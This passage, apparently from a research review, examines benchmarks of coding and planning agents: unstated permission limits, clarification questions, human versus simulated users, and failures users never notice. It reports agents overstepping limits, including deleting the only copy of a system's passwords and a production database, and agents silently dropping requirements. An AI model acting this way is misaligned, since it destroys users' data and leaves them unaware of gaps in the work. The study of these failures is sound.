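To count an action as harmful, researchers must decide what the user would have allowed, even if the user never said so. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two junk files, a readme, some notes and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding products tested deleted the passwords, and Claude Code deleted all five files.

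Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario, identical except that only one states what the agent may do. Claude Code exceeded its permissions in 0.0% of runs with that statement and 17.1% of runs without it. A benchmark that spells out every limit therefore tests whether agents obey limits, but provides little evidence about whether they can infer them.

How to judge the 17.1% depends on which limits a careful person would have worked out. These cases differ a good deal:

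| Request | Unstated limit | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy this folder | Keep the only copy of the passwords | Anyone who opened the file |
| Fix a problem on the test system | Leave the live database alone | Any engineer |
| Delete the old branch | Delete only login-old | Only the user, but anyone can see that several branches fit |
| Arrange a meeting, using any material that looks useful | Don't open the validation packet | Only the user |

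It seems fair to hold the agent responsible in the first two cases. The second resembles a reported 2026 incident that Ji and colleagues cite, in which a coding agent working on a test system deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS. But the agent could do this only because it had access to the production system, so whoever gave it that access is partly responsible.

In the case of the branches, the agent can tell that it has no way of knowing the answer. Its mistake is to guess and delete something irreversibly. In the last case, AM-Bench's meeting task, the instruction encourages the forbidden step, so an agent that takes it is hardly to blame.

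Liu and colleagues' high-stakes tasks raise the same difficulty even though their instructions are clear. Some increase the scale of a request, such as from one item to ten, and the correct response is to refuse or ask for confirmation. This might annoy a user who wants ten items. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only 6.7% of the high-stakes pairs, and excluding them would raise its overall score from 37% to 41%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios encode a reasonable default, and that in practice an organisation's rules or a user's preferences often set the boundary. The approval tasks in AppWorld-UL are easier to judge when the user has told the agent to check back.

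DRIFT-BENCH's safe action rate counts only questions as precautions. Opening the settings file would not count, even though that is how a careful person would discover the passwords.

The harness can also enforce limits that the model fails to infer. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, had out-of-scope rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. But these rates don't measure whether the agent finished the task, so a harness that constantly interrupts would score well. Constant interruptions may also not protect the user for long. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Confirmation therefore makes most sense for actions that are broad or hard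 to undo.

These rates don't estimate how often agents do damage in everyday use. *SNARE* (2026) found out-of-scope actions in 19.5% of 10,000 runs with harmless requests, but it steers each agent towards the scenarios that most often cause such actions. Qu and colleagues likewise keep only scenarios in which a reckless agent would break more limits than a cautious one.

Researchers could judge unstated limits less arbitrarily by giving the same incomplete requests to experienced people who haven't seen the grading rules. An agent that deletes the password file has been careless if nearly all of these people leave it alone. But if half of them open the validation packet, the instruction should include the rule against opening it, and the benchmark should report violations of that rule separately.

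## How real users write requests and answer questions

Researchers or language models wrote most of the faulty requests described above, and language models answered most of the questions. Studies of people can show whether real requests have the same faults and real users give the same kinds of answers. The existing studies provide better evidence about answers than about requests.

### What people leave out

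More than half of the faulty requests that Wang and colleagues sorted for NoisyToolBench lacked key information, but volunteers had written those requests on assignment. The volunteers were graduates who had used language models before, and they could probably see which details each API needed. But a volunteer who isn't actually booking a trip has little reason to get the dates right. It is therefore hard to say whether ordinary users would make more mistakes or fewer.

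Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 1,000 requests were faulty. If they put each faulty request in only one category, at least 15% were faulty, because fewer than 150 requests couldn't produce their rounded percentages.

Logs of people at work show users pursuing their own goals rather than invented ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. One type is the "vague requester", who gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent. The most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal but keeps correcting how the agent carries it out.

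These user types don't show how often requests are incomplete. A nitpicker may leave details out of the first message and supply them later as corrections. A vague requester may be happy with any sensible choice, in which case nothing is missing from the request.

Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, but many of those prompts may have been clear, so the rate of complaints isn't a good measure of how often requests are unclear. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a readme file, but it began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

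Researchers can't tell from prompts alone whether requests are well specified, because the same request can be complete in one user's account and ambiguous in another's. They would also need the user's files and some record of what the user wanted. The query pairs that Wen and colleagues collected from junior researchers come close to such a record, because each person's rewrite shows what the first version lacked. But people rewrite a query only after noticing that the result is poor, so the pairs miss cases where the user didn't notice.

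### Short requests in ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started with 10,456,576 queries that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. They grouped similar queries and had GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 from each of the 250 largest groups. The model judged 233 groups coherent and wrote a short scenario for each. Developers then turned scenarios into 100 tasks, each with a request, files and sometimes simulated apps.

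This process preserves the topics people ask about but not their phrasing, because the developers wrote the requests, which have a median length of 43 words. Any omissions, typing errors and false beliefs in the original queries are probably lost. The workspaces are deliberately messy. They contain a median of 188 files, and some workspaces include outdated records or phishing emails.

Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each. One model didn't run in one harness, so there were 53,100 runs in total. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%.

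Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that the benchmark combines "short requests" with realistic workspaces, and that even the leading models fail about four tasks in ten. Each task has only one version of its request, and without a longer version to compare, we can't tell from the scores how much the brevity matters.

The failures Koc and colleagues describe also point to other causes. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that determined the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed. In 331 runs, the agent's only fault was not naming the files, although the request asked for them. Across the benchmark, dropping the requirements about naming sources and handling outdated information would raise GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.5% to 74.7%. Rubio-Licht reports that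 51% of failures involved omitted information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it. A more detailed request might still have helped some of these agents.

### Planning with someone who knows more

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and some incomplete or outdated records. An *operator*, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but the operator knows it has to be back by 10:00.

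Because these are mathematical planning problems, a program can find the best plan with and without each fact. Tang and colleagues can therefore calculate how much a fact matters instead of relying on someone's opinion. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. For any other plan,

loss = (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan) / cost of the best plan,

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that doesn't know whether a fact holds must choose one plan for both cases. The *regret* of not knowing the fact is the loss of the safest such plan in its worse case:

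regret = minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't).

The regret is zero if the same plan is best in both cases. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it wouldn't help. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

A fact's regret also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's deadline has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has the opposite pattern, with regrets of 0 and 0.141. An agent can't write a fixed list of the most important questions at the start, because each answer can change the value of the remaining questions.

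Tang and colleagues also include *twins*, facts that resemble important ones but don't affect the best plan. For example, Vehicle 2 has a deadline too, but it doesn't change the best plan. If an agent learns twins as often as the facts that matter, it isn't choosing its questions well.

### What people said after a wrong plan

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. These people had notes containing the hidden facts, a check of whether each plan would work, and optional hints about which note a question was about. The table compares their 321 replies with those of two simulated operators. The default operator is a language model with a single prompt, and CalOp is the version that Tang and colleagues adjusted to behave more like people.

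| Measure | People | Default operator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a reply | 24 characters | 35 characters | 25 characters |
| Facts disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

When a plan was wrong, people often just said so or gave a hint, while the default operator almost always supplied the fact needed to fix it.

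The 43% isn't a good estimate of how often people would do this at work. Participants were told to answer only questions about a specific vehicle, person or other object, so that an agent couldn't collect everything by asking "any other constraints?" A participant who rejected a plan without explaining why may have been following that rule. A real dispatcher who wanted the vans to leave on time would have more reason to explain. The comparison with the default operator is still informative, because the default operator had the same rule and volunteered the facts anyway.

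The difference in replies had little effect on the final plans. With people, 32.9% of first plans and 7.6% of final plans were infeasible, compared with 48.5% and 6.1% with the default operator. The agent could revise a rejected plan twice, which evidently made up for many unhelpful replies.

### How CalOp works and how agents fared

CalOp produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program chooses what kind of reply to give, using rates observed in some of the human sessions. It decides, for example, whether to reject a plan without explanation, how many facts to reveal and how long the reply should be.
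2. A language model picks the facts that the agent's message asks about.
3. The same model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

The first step largely explains why CalOp leaves out the correcting fact about as often as people do. Across 11 measures of how it replies, CalOp's average distance from people was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the default operator. But this comparison includes replies from the participants whose behaviour set CalOp's rates, and Tang and colleagues had already tried several other versions. A comparison with new participants would be stronger evidence. In a separate test, only 1.1% of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented.

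Tang and colleagues then used CalOp to test four models on all 43 tasks. The last column gives the loss in the full-information condition.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss, first plan | Loss, final plan | Loss, told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
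| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, so nearly all of its loss came from facts it didn't find. It asked plenty of questions but wasn't very good at choosing them. Before its first plan, it found 52% of the facts that mattered and 41% of the twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions and found 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

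These results partly reflect the ban on broad questions. In many workplaces, asking a dispatcher "Is anything different today?" would get a useful answer. In Ask2Decide the question returns no information, so the agent has to guess which objects might have a hidden fact attached.

The final plans are a poor measure of whether a model asks questions. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked any, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 because it learned from each rejection that something was wrong. Outside a benchmark, a driver may have followed the first plan to the wrong place before anyone rejects it.

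CalOp didn't make the test consistently harder than the default operator did. On 24 tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the first plan was infeasible on 16 tasks with CalOp and 14 with the default operator, but the final plan was optimal on 20 tasks with CalOp and 17 with the default. With one run per task, these differences could easily be chance. Under both operators, missing facts hurt results far more than the choice of operator did.

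### People in place of τ-bench's simulated customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. They had chosen these tasks by running GPT-4o five times on each task with a simulated customer and taking three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%.

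GPT-4o's average success rate with US participants was 45.2%, close to its average with simulated customers, but the results for particular tasks differed more. With the participants, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three out of five simulated runs.

Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably luck, since an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level has only three tasks.

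Success rates also varied between groups of people. GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A benchmark with one simulated customer can't measure differences like these.

Seshadri and colleagues then examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and the agent alone for about 24%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40% and about 49%. People sometimes wrote ambiguously, misunderstood something or did only part of what the task required. Real customers probably cause failures less often than this, because the participants were following someone else's script and could forget part of it more easily than a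 customer would forget their own request.

Simulated customers were also more polite and asked about twice as many questions. Politeness may not matter much, but other habits can make a test of clarification too easy. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. It found that the simulated users' most common fault was revealing information too early. Conversations with this fault had a success rate only 4 percentage points lower than the others, so a developer looking at scores would hardly notice it. But when an agent receives details without asking, the test doesn't show whether it would have asked for them.

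Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a user who wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. In two replays with a simulated user, one agent delivered image files and the other delivered only prompts for making them. The simulated user was similarly positive about both.

### Answers that don't exist until someone asks

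A real user may not have an answer ready, unlike a simulated user with a fixed script. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) reports a study of a programming assistant, Aporia, that asks developers about design decisions. Nine participants said its questions raised points they hadn't considered, and one said they would otherwise have missed at least five decisions.

For these developers, some of K, the knowledge that only the user holds, didn't exist until the assistant asked. Benchmarks with fixed scripts leave out this benefit of asking, as well as the difficulty that users may change an answer they have just thought of after seeing the result.

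### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it can detect its own uncertainty to some extent.

In SWE-chat, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it (about 3% of turns, compared with 3.5% to 5.2%). Baumann and colleagues note that their rate of questions is much lower than Anthropic's. The two studies may be counting different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's dedicated question tool, and a count of such calls would miss questions that the agent writes in an ordinary message. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping is broader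 and includes requests for test results and passwords. The studies also differ in their users and dates.

A rate of 3% isn't necessarily too low. The median turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, and many short turns need no question. The reasons for stopping are more informative:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
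| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in eight was explicitly about a vague or incomplete request, though stops to offer a choice between approaches can also involve something the user left open. Some of the interruptions that supplied missing context probably answered questions Claude Code should have asked. But that category, 32% of interruptions, also includes corrections of the agent's mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often Claude Code failed to ask.

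Claude classified these sessions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the data by hand. Anthropic also cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Both comparisons cover only Claude Code. SWE-chat also has sessions from Codex, Cursor and other products, so researchers could make the same comparison for other developers' agents.

### Guesses that leave no trace

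If an agent fills a gap in a request with a guess and the user accepts the result, the log contains a request, some finished work and perhaps a thank-you, just like the log of a complete request carried out correctly. Such cases are likely to be common, since the deep research agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually answered incomplete questions without any sign of noticing the gap.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) tries to find some of these cases by having a language model search conversations for failures that the user didn't react to, such as a requirement the AI silently dropped. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) uses the same idea to compare users with different levels of skill. Conversations failed 24% of the time for the least fluent users and 64% of the time for highly fluent ones, but 85.6% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with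 22.1% for highly fluent users.

By these figures, the least fluent users noticed a failure in about 3.5% of their conversations, while highly fluent users noticed one in about 50%. Failures went unnoticed in about 21% and 14% of conversations, respectively. A company that counted only complaints would conclude that its product worked best for the least fluent users, who were also the least able to tell when it had failed.

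Even this method can find a dropped requirement only if the user stated it. Suppose a user wants a shirt refunded to a particular card but doesn't say so, and the agent picks the other one. If the user doesn't notice, the conversation contains no evidence of the mistake for the model to find. To detect such cases, researchers would have to show users the agent's assumptions and ask whether they were right.

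Logs can also miss failures that users noticed. SWE-chat omits sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, because the logging tool never publishes them. The sessions it includes have an average success rating of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 66 if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero, and to 51 if 30% were.
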